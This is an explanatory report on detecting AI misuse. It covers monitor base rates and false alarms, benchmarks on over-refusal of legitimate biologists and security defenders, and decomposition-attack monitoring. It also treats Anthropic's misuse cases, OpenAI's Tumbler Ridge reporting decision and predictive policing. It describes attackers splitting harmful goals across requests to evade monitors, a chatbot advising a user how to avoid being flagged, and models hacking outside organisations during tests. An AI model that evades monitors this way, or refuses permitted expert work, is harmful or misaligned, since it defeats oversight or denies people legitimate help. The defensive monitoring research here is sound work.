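When attacks are this rare, a single flag does not prove guilt, but several useful responses are still possible. A sceptic could doubt that any monitor will ever be accurate enough to predict such attacks. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, predicts that the basic difficulties of detecting misuse will remain even if AI becomes much more trustworthy.

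A host can respond to alarms with actions that do little harm and can be reversed. The 5,000 false alarms in the example affect one harmless exchange in 2,000. If they were spread evenly across users, a person who had 20 exchanges a day would lose an answer about once every 100 days, and the host would interrupt 95% of attacks. This trade-off is worthwhile if the answers matter little and the attacks could be severe.

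Precision also improves where attacks are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that roughly 8% of real queries are malicious, though its definition of misuse covers much more than serious attacks. At that base rate, about 44% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate are correct, even though its error rates are far worse than the invented monitor's.

A host can raise the base rate by monitoring only sensitive topics, but this improves precision only if it removes false alarms. Suppose all 10 attacks in the example fall among 100,000 exchanges about biology. If the false-positive rate in that group were still 0.05%, there would be only 50 false alarms and precision would be 16%. But if all 5,000 original false alarms came from those exchanges, the group's false-positive rate would be 5% and precision would stay at 0.19%. Excluding cooking questions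 that the monitor never flagged would save computation without improving precision.

Vetting lets a host exempt some of the harmless experts who set off alarms. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also vets users. If vetted users accounted for half the false alarms in the example and the host exempted them, precision would double, but only to 0.38%. The host would also need to be confident that no attacker had passed the vetting.

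Evidence collected over an account's history can be stronger than a single flag. If one account in a million belongs to an attacker, one flag from the hypothetical monitor raises the probability that the flagged account is an attacker's to 0.19%. A second, equally strong and fully independent flag would raise it to 78%. But flags on the same account are seldom independent, because a virologist who sets off the monitor on Monday will probably ask something similar on Tuesday. If 20% of harmless people flagged once are flagged again, compared with 95% of attackers, the second flag raises the probability to only about 0.9%. A host learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a false identity, than from another flag about the same subject.

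Some detectors avoid false alarms because they look for something they can identify with certainty. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* gives the example of a system that detects network scans by counting how many machines an outside device contacts. It produces no false alarms because a scan consists of contacting many machines. A host can write a similar rule for a known malicious file, but a user's purpose does not appear in the data in the same way.

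### How often do models refuse legitimate experts?

False alarms affect some professions more than others, so people in those professions can be refused often even when the average refusal rate is tiny. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues measured this for protein design in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 harmless requests about human proteins, made matching versions about proteins from dangerous microbes or toxins, and sent them all to 19 models.

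Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 33.3% of the harmless requests but every request in the most sensitive group, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals brought no improvement in that group.

A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has few safeguards. Three of the 13 models refused only one of 75 requests for help with openly harmful tasks. But a model can do well on both measures: Grok 4.20 refused all 75 harmful requests and only 3% of the harmless ones. The test did not include jailbreaks, which might have changed that result. The researchers, who work for a company, built their requests from protein databases, so the percentages do not measure how often working biologists are refused.

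Newer models still make such mistakes. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test on 23 September in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human cells from patient samples before genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered it. This was a single question, and the author says Claude's refusals vary even within one release. A refusal may matter more in an emergency. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a report that Claude's restrictions hampered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

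The best measurements for computer security come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening, or closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Rates for current models may differ, but commercial models also blocked Hugging Face's investigators in 2026.

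Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap, but removing the claim from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them too. An attacker can easily claim to have permission, but would find it much harder to get through vetting.

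## How early and how reliably are real attacks recognised?

A host can read every request and still miss an attack, because the harmful purpose may not appear in any single request. In April 2026, an app studio in China was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation.

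### Why a monitor needs memory

In a decomposition attack, someone pursues a harmful goal through separate requests that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define such an attack by two conditions: the requests together are enough to achieve the goal, and no single request is. For a monitor, this means that

P(harmful goal | latest message) ≈ 0, but P(harmful goal | all messages so far) → 1

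A monitor that reads only the latest message finds nothing to flag, while one that has read the earlier messages could become nearly certain.

One of Anthropic's cases shows how earlier messages can help a monitor judge a request. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents, and Anthropic found each of these requests mundane. But he also had Claude help with briefings to his director, which openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. A monitor would have to connect the routine requests with those briefings to see what they were for.

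The requests that together reveal an attack may be in one conversation, spread across an account's conversations, or spread across several accounts. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. A Russian team building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Conversely, one account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A host that treats each account as one person can therefore miss links between accounts or combine strangers' requests into a meaningless pattern.

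Memory also uses computing power. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every new message, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages over a 72-message conversation, instead of the 72 it would process by reading each message once.

### When does the first flag come?

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published their benchmark in October 2026. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at all. This benchmark also measures when the monitor flags it, because a flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker comes too late to stop the leak.

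The benchmark consists of about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work. The harmful goals in the decomposition attacks come from an older dataset, which splits each goal into three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. Google's Gemma 4 acted as the agent and simulated the results of its actions, so no real system was involved. Other transcripts contain only harmless tasks, mix harmless requests into an attack, or end with the agent refusing. A further 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

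For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent writes a fraudulent email to a company's employees and, at message 25, commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, and a flag before or after it does not count.

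The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose language models instructed to score how suspicious a conversation was, and three used specialised safety classifiers. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. With Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, four of the 14 exceeded that limit at every threshold. The other ten flagged 78% to 96% of the decomposition attacks, but their timing was much worse. For the seven monitors that the researchers discuss most, the first flag fell inside the harm window in 14% to 50% of attacks. For one of the others, it did so in only 6%.

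The table compares four of these monitors. Each figure uses the threshold that gives the best result within the 10% limit, so the two figures in a row may come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
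| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picks out of the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation raised the share of attacks flagged by about 16 percentage points. The window figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the test. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts, the window figures fell by about 12 points on average, and the share of attacks flagged hardly changed.

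Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks raised its first flag before the window in 57% of attacks, often on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Many hosts would welcome a flag at that point because they could stop the agent before it did any harm, so the low scores exaggerate the failure. But when the researchers started the window four messages earlier, the scores of the five monitors they rechecked rose by only 14 to 27 points, so many flags came even earlier than that. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves, and that in one case nothing harmful had appeared yet.

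An early flag can still stop an attack, but it is a prediction about what the user will do next. A harmless user may take the same preparatory steps, so the host could interrupt someone who has done nothing objectionable. The exact start of the window is also a matter of judgement. AI models marked it for the decomposition attacks, and when a second model marked 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in only 67.5% of them.

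The transcripts with refusals show another reason for early flags. In some of them, the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. Even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A host that wants to stop an agent would agree, but one looking for dangerous users might still want to know who made the request.

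Judging the agent's actions mattered most for prompt injection. The monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation scored a harmful transcript above a harmless one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Both kinds of transcript contained the planted instructions and differed only in whether the agent obeyed them. The same approach applied to the agent's current action ranked the transcripts correctly 98.5% of the time and raised its first flag inside the window in 95% of attacks. These attacks may be easier to catch in the benchmark than in practice, because the researchers told Gemma to write out some reasoning before each action, and an agent that didn't do so would give a monitor less warning.

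### How far do these results carry over to a real service?

The benchmark's 10% limit applies to whole transcripts, whereas Anthropic's combination of probe and classifier flagged 0.05% of single exchanges in real traffic. At that rate, a conversation of seven exchanges would have at most a 0.35% chance of being flagged, which is nearly 30 times lower than the benchmark's limit. A host that used the benchmark's limit could interrupt one harmless conversation in ten.

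A host cannot simply raise the threshold until false alarms become tolerable. Pramod and colleagues also tried a 2% limit on false alarms for their three main monitors, with both kinds of attack. In five of the six combinations, the monitor gave its highest possible score to more than 2% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could meet the limit. The benchmark therefore gives little indication of how many attacks these monitors would catch if they had to flag transcripts as rarely as a commercial service does.

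The transcripts are also fixed, so no attacker in them notices a block and tries something else. The share of attacks flagged fell by one to five percentage points when harmless requests were mixed in, but the mixing was not a response to the monitor. The researchers warn that a good score does not show how a monitor would perform against someone determined to avoid it.

### Linking one user's separate conversations

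The Oxford monitors read one conversation each. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied what a host gains by connecting a user's requests across separate conversations. They wrote difficult questions about biology and computer security that well-protected models refuse and weaker models cannot answer. They then measured how much a covert user could learn by splitting the questions up.

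An attacker could learn a good deal by splitting up harmful questions. When asked harmful biology questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to only 1.3%, because it refused nearly all of them. When researchers split the questions, they got the right answer about half the time, though guessing accounts for part of that figure because the questions were multiple-choice. A weaker model without safeguards helped assemble the answers, but it could seldom answer the questions alone.

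Brown and colleagues tested a classifier that judged each request separately. It ranked a fragment of a harmful question above a fragment of a harmless one only 60% of the time, and 76% after they trained it on examples of the same attack. They then built a monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and judges them together. This raised the share of correct rankings from 71% to 86% with Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, but only from 76% to 79% with the smaller trained classifier.

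Even with a score of 86%, a harmless user looks more suspicious than an attacker in 14% of comparisons. False alarms increased when harmful requests made up a small part of an attacker's history. The researchers conclude that covert misuse still often escapes detection.

The models in these monitors date from 2024, and the more capable one made much better use of the history, so a current model might do better. The test was also harder than ordinary traffic in one respect, because even the harmless users asked about subjects close to weapons and hacking. But it assumed that the host could trace every request to the right person, which can easily fail, as it did with the Russian drone team and the reseller's customers.

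### An espionage campaign noticed by its persistence

Companies' reports on real misuse show what attackers had already done by the time somebody noticed, which benchmarks cannot show. The reports are selective, because companies choose which cases to include and nobody can report an undetected attack.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented case. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software broke each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they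 worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which no human team could have matched.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and had to investigate to find out what it was. The attack's sustained activity, rather than a single alarming request, had eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

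By then the group had succeeded in a handful of intrusions. Claude had collected passwords, copied data from internal databases and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. There were signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, in which case closing the accounts would not have ended the intrusions. Anthropic gives no starting date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it ran before anyone noticed.

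The timings in the report suggest that a monitor has little time to act. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and get in, with two to ten minutes of human attention. Extracting a database took another two to six hours. A monitor that flags an attack only after a day of persistent activity would be too late to prevent an intrusion like this, though it could still limit the number of victims. Anthropic later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

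Blocking individual requests does not always stop a persistent group either. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that runs without Claude.

### Biological research with an unclear purpose

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The table shows what it reported about each case.

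| Research | Signs that Anthropic describes | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus (May 2026) | A classifier blocked help with a grant application, and the application named a military institute | A platform was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models |
| Avian influenza (May 2026) | The user hid their location and identity; the first signal is not stated | Several weeks of planning and data analysis, over thousands of messages |
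| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox (undated) | The account shared infrastructure with a network of banned accounts | Claude Opus 5 had drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms (account banned May 2026) | Access from a region that Anthropic does not serve | The researcher had built a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Bacterial and viral proteins (accounts banned May 2026) | Access from such a region, and instructions to keep the proteins' identities vague | Several redesign projects and quarterly progress reports |

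In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application. It did not need memory across requests because the subject itself was restricted. But the blocked text did not show who was behind the request. Anthropic investigated because of the military connection, and only then discovered the platform. Anthropic had less to examine because the platform's developers used a service that kept no record of its content.

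Anthropic closed the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The platform later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse. An early and correct flag stopped one application, but the chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

The influenza researcher received less useful help. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help with data and study design. An independent review would be more convincing, since the company is assessing its own products.

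The classifiers let the orthopoxvirus application through and hardly interfered with the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were experts studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. The work could have led to medicines. In two of these three cases, Anthropic says the reason for the ban was access from a forbidden region, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

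Institutional ties are weak evidence too. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who would allow only trusted researchers to use models this capable. Anthropic likewise concludes that a classifier alone cannot tell good purposes from bad in such technical work.

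### Early warning or certainty

Evidence builds up as an attack proceeds, so a host that waits for more evidence acts later. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as a harmless user to send each request in an attack. If the requests were independent, each one would triple the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. The probability would reach about 2% after nine requests and would not pass 50% until the thirteenth.

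If an attack needs ten requests, a host that waits until it is 50% sure the user is an attacker will act too late. A host that acts after the ninth request will stop the attack, but will also interrupt about 51 harmless users for every attacker. Hosts usually need more requests than this to become confident, because related requests, like repeated flags, are seldom independent.

Changing a monitor's threshold involves the same choice. Pramod and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold can delay a first flag from before the harm window to during it. It also reduces false alarms, but the monitor will then miss some attacks entirely.

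How long a host can safely wait before acting depends on how quickly the harm would follow. An agent can break into a network within hours, so the host must interrupt it on fairly weak evidence or accept that it will often act too late. Laboratory work on a virus usually takes months or years, so a host can withhold an answer immediately and investigate for weeks before judging the person who asked, though even a long investigation may not show what the research was for.

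## When should a prediction about a person be acted on?

A host that suspects a user of planning violence can close the account, tell the police, or both. The two steps need different evidence. Someone who writes out violent plans has already broken the host's rules, so what they wrote is enough to justify a ban. A report to the police usually rests on a prediction about something the person may never do. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user without reporting her, and eight months later she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

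### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had closed the account but made no report because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". The threshold for reporting at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*.

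The reviewers may not have agreed, although the evidence for this is a claim that no court has tested. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that people suing OpenAI allege two employees who examined the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her, on this second account, how to avoid being flagged again. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal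 Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

The monitor had therefore worked in June, and staff had enforced the ban. The failures were the decision not to report her and the search for returning users, which missed her second account. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the case "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. That describes at most the decision not to report her, and even there the reviewers may have correctly applied a bad rule. It doesn't describe the failure to catch the second account, which got past an automated system.

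A ban was also a poor defence against this kind of attack. Van Rootselaar did not need ChatGPT to fire a gun, whereas someone who needs a model's help to alter a virus loses something essential when the host refuses. Closing her account took away a conversation partner, but OpenAI also lost track of what she wrote next because it failed to recognise her when she returned. Only people outside the company could have intervened in person.

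Nobody can say whether a report from OpenAI would have led police to do more. Police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, and Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier police contact with the family over firearms. An officer who read OpenAI's report alongside that history might have seen a danger that neither showed alone. Or police might have added the report to a file that they had already not acted on enough.

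### What changed after the attack

O'Leary's letter of 26 February described a looser rule for referrals. Reviewers can now report a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if the conversation doesn't reveal the target, means and timing. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made these changes several months earlier and would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Global News asked exactly when the rule had changed and got no answer. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in which he regretted that nobody had alerted the authorities, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

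On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new rule raised the number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown either. Outsiders also cannot judge the referrals' precision without knowing their outcomes. Still, the number is large compared with the 146 government requests for the content of users' data that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of the year. The company now seems to volunteer information about violence more often than governments ask it for content, though the periods differ. It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

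By November, victims' families, survivors, the province of British Columbia and the school district had 41 lawsuits pending in a federal court in California. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police, that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December the judge ordered most of the sealed material about the chats to be made public. She had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI was liable.

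Canadian law left the choice to the company. Under privacy legislation, firms "may" disclose personal information when they believe there is a risk of significant harm, and Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* quotes experts who want a duty to inform the police. As introduced in June, the government's digital safety bill, C-34 (Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026), contains no such duty in its sections on chatbots. It would require a chatbot that receives a stated intention to kill or seriously hurt someone to end the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often it has notified them.

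The bill was not yet law at the start of December. It passed second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* from Rebel News, a partisan outlet, and a committee was hearing witnesses in late November. British Columbia's attorney general also wants changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to paNOW's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

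### What one outcome cannot show

Anyone who reads the June 2025 flag today knows about the later attack, but the reviewers did not. The attack shows that one banned user was dangerous. To judge what a reviewer should have concluded from the account alone, we would also need to know how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

OpenAI's assurance that it would report the account today has the same weakness. O'Leary gave that assurance sixteen days after the shooting, when everyone at the company knew whose account it was. A better test would mix the account with several hundred others that the monitor flagged in the same months, and have reviewers apply the new rule without knowing any of the outcomes. The rule would look useful if they picked out this account and 20 others, but the assurance would mean little if they picked out half of all the accounts.

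Hindsight can also mislead when a flagged person never attacks anyone. The flag may have been wrong, or a relative or doctor may have stepped in. Outcomes are still the best evidence a host can get about its threshold, provided it collects them for everyone it flagged, not only for those who made the news.

### Should companies report sooner?

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a mistaken report may lead only to an unpleasant police visit, while failing to report a real threat may lead to deaths. If so, the rule for weak alarms, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed attack, supports reporting at a fairly low probability, provided the police can act on the reports.

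Identifying more future attackers can mean reporting many more people who never attack anyone. In an invented example, a host bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and four of those users later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the host reports 200 accounts, including one of the four. Under a looser rule, it reports 5,000, including three of the four.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule | Added by loosening |
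|---|---|---|---|
| People reported | 200 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Future attackers among them | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reports per attacker | 200 | 1,667 | 2,400 |

The last column matters most for the decision, because the host could have found the first attacker without loosening the rule. If the police prevented one in four of the attacks they heard about, preventing each further attack would take 9,600 more reports. That might be acceptable if each report led to a phone call from a trained counsellor, but it would be much harder to defend if each one sent armed officers to someone's home.

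Supporters of earlier reporting can argue that the company should not try to reach certainty by itself. It sees only the conversations, whereas the police may know about a gun licence, a previous threat or a worried neighbour. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence from the company, but only if somebody checks the other records before acting and the police can handle the volume. Most national forces can manage two reports a day from one company, but thousands from every large chatbot service might make the urgent ones hard to find. A panel between the company and the police could help. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, describes reported talks on letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police.

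A second argument concerns who sets the threshold. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that letting developers decide for themselves what counts as an appropriate safety framework is risky. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, complained that the government could not see into the "black box" of OpenAI's threshold. But a legal duty that penalized companies for failing to report, and not for reporting too much, would lead them to report too much. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation made a similar argument to Parliament about the removal of lawful posts. Making companies disclose their criteria and counts, as C-34 would, avoids that incentive but leaves the decision with the company.

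Monitoring may also discourage people from speaking openly, though this effect is harder to measure. People tell chatbots about rage, violent fantasies and suicidal thoughts, sometimes because they have nobody else to tell. If they expect the police to read these messages, some will stop writing them, including perhaps a few whom a calm answer would have steered towards help. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of both self-censorship and police review. One counterargument is that people in California still see therapists, who have a duty there to protect others from a dangerous patient. OpenAI's lawyers reject the comparison because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. In practice, therapists also differ from monitors because they have met the person they are judging and can ask more questions later, while a monitor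 scores millions of strangers.

We don't have figures that establish how many people would stop speaking openly for fear of being reported. A company could reduce this harm by stating plainly what it reports and reporting nothing else, so that a user who describes an angry dream doesn't have to guess whether it will be reported. The company can't do much about a determined attacker who reads the same rules or moves to an unsupervised copy of the model, where no one would report them.

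### Two older attempts: Chicago and Plainfield

In 2013 Chicago's police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a statistical model rated as most at risk of gun violence. The model used arrest records and measured how closely each person was linked to earlier homicide victims through people who had been arrested together. Commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do about them.

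Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2016. Chicago had 405 homicide victims in the year they studied, and three of them, under 1%, were on the list. Under 1% of the people on the list were killed, so it was wrong about almost all of them if read as a prediction of death within the year. But their risk was nearly 50 times the average for the city's roughly 2.7 million people, so the model did identify people at unusually high risk.

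The evaluators found no benefit from acting on the list. People on it were as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide as similar people who were not. They were also more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because detectives used the list to look for suspects, even though officials had presented the programme as a way to protect people at risk.

Being on the list could also do harm. Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with no record of violence, told The Verge in 2021 that neighbours took the police visits as a sign that he was an informer, and that he was later shot twice. This is his own account of why he was shot, but it makes it hard to dismiss the harm from a visit as minor. The city eventually extended its scoring to nearly 400,000 people before shutting the system down in November 2019. Its inspector general then criticised the unreliable scores and the use of arrests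 that had never led to a conviction.

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought software from Geolitica that predicted where crimes would happen rather than who would commit them. It marked small areas for officers to patrol during a given shift, each with a predicted type of crime. In 2023 Sankin and Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation, compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 predictions matched, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was about 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

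Such low figures do not prove that the software did worse than guessing, because crime is rare in any one small area during any one shift. Successful patrols could also lower the hit rate by deterring predicted crimes, but this probably explains little here, since a police captain said the department had hardly used the predictions. Plainfield dropped the software, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

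Unlike both systems, a chatbot bases its flag on what the person wrote rather than on who else the police arrested or where the person lives. That makes the flag fairer and probably more informative. But violent words are far more common than violent acts, and Chicago's experience suggests also asking, before reporting anyone, what the recipient will do with the name and whether there is evidence that this helps.

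### What a flagged person is owed

If most flagged people are harmless, a host has to design its procedure mainly for them. A person who has done nothing yet has a strong claim against punishment, but a weaker one against a brief, easily corrected check. The procedure should therefore be more demanding for harsher responses.

A person should review a prediction before anyone acts on it, and OpenAI already has people do this before a referral. A reviewer who sees only the transcript can still mistake a novelist or a frightened relative for a threat, so reviewers need to understand such cases and have the authority to disagree with the score.

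Explaining a refusal or a ban to the user is easy, because they find out about it anyway and the host only has to add the reason. Telling someone about a police report is riskier, because the warning might prompt a real attacker to act sooner or destroy evidence. The host could wait until the police have finished and then tell the person what it sent. Otherwise, someone the police cleared may never learn why an officer called or that a record still exists.

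An appeal should go to somebody who did not make the first decision. Restoring an account doesn't withdraw a report already made to the police, so a host that finds it was wrong would also have to tell them and ask them to correct their file. C-34 provides such rights unevenly. If a social media company took down a post as suspected intimate imagery or child abuse material, the user who posted it would get notice, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. The bill's chatbot sections give a banned or reported user none of these.

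Limits on keeping data conflict with one of the changes that Tumbler Ridge prompted, which is recognising banned users who return, because a host must keep something that identifies them. A short identifying record with the reason for the ban and an expiry date would be enough and would expose less about the user. The host could delete the full conversations once any appeal or investigation has ended. When a social media company removes a violent post, C-34 would require it to keep the material for a year and then generally destroy it, but again the rule does not cover chatbots.

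By contrast, a separate bill that Canada is considering would make providers of electronic services keep more data about their customers' activity and lower the threshold for police to obtain it, in some cases without a warrant, according to the Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). Police could then scrutinize a person over old records even if the company that held them had reviewed them and decided there was nothing to report.

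## What would justify letting a system block attacks on its own?

Classifiers already routinely stop answers halfway through without human approval. It is less clear whether systems should also suspend accounts, disconnect machines or change software without that approval.

The case for letting a system block attacks on its own should rest on five specific claims that can be tested, because "this system is trustworthy" is too vague to check. The host should show that (1) it knows how often the system misses attacks and how often it blocks harmless people, (2) the tests behind those figures resemble real use, (3) the figures hold when attackers adapt, (4) the host can undo mistakes, and (5) a named person or organisation is responsible for the damage that remains.

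### What a host never finds out

When a system automatically blocks a request and the user leaves, nobody learns whether an attack would have followed, so it is hard to tell whether the block was right. The host can count its blocks without knowing how many attacks they prevented. Attacks the system misses may also go unrecorded, unless a victim notices and someone connects the attack to the model. Published cases don't supply the missing evidence, because they include only attacks that somebody caught.

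Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests as early as April 2026. The company discovered this only in July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told them that Anthropic found the attacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common such hacking is.

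A host can recover some of the missing evidence by planting known attacks in live traffic and counting how many the system stops. It can also have the system record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment, though real attacks then get through unless another safeguard stops them. Appeals reveal only some false alarms, because many harmless users who are blocked will never appeal.

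Comparing two monitors that work differently can also give a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose one finds 40 attacks in a month, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first monitor caught 20 of the second's 30, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all attacks, there were 60, and both monitors missed 10. The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same attacks.

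### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester sends a system n attacks and it catches all of them. Its miss rate may still be above zero. If it misses each attack with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

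For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests.

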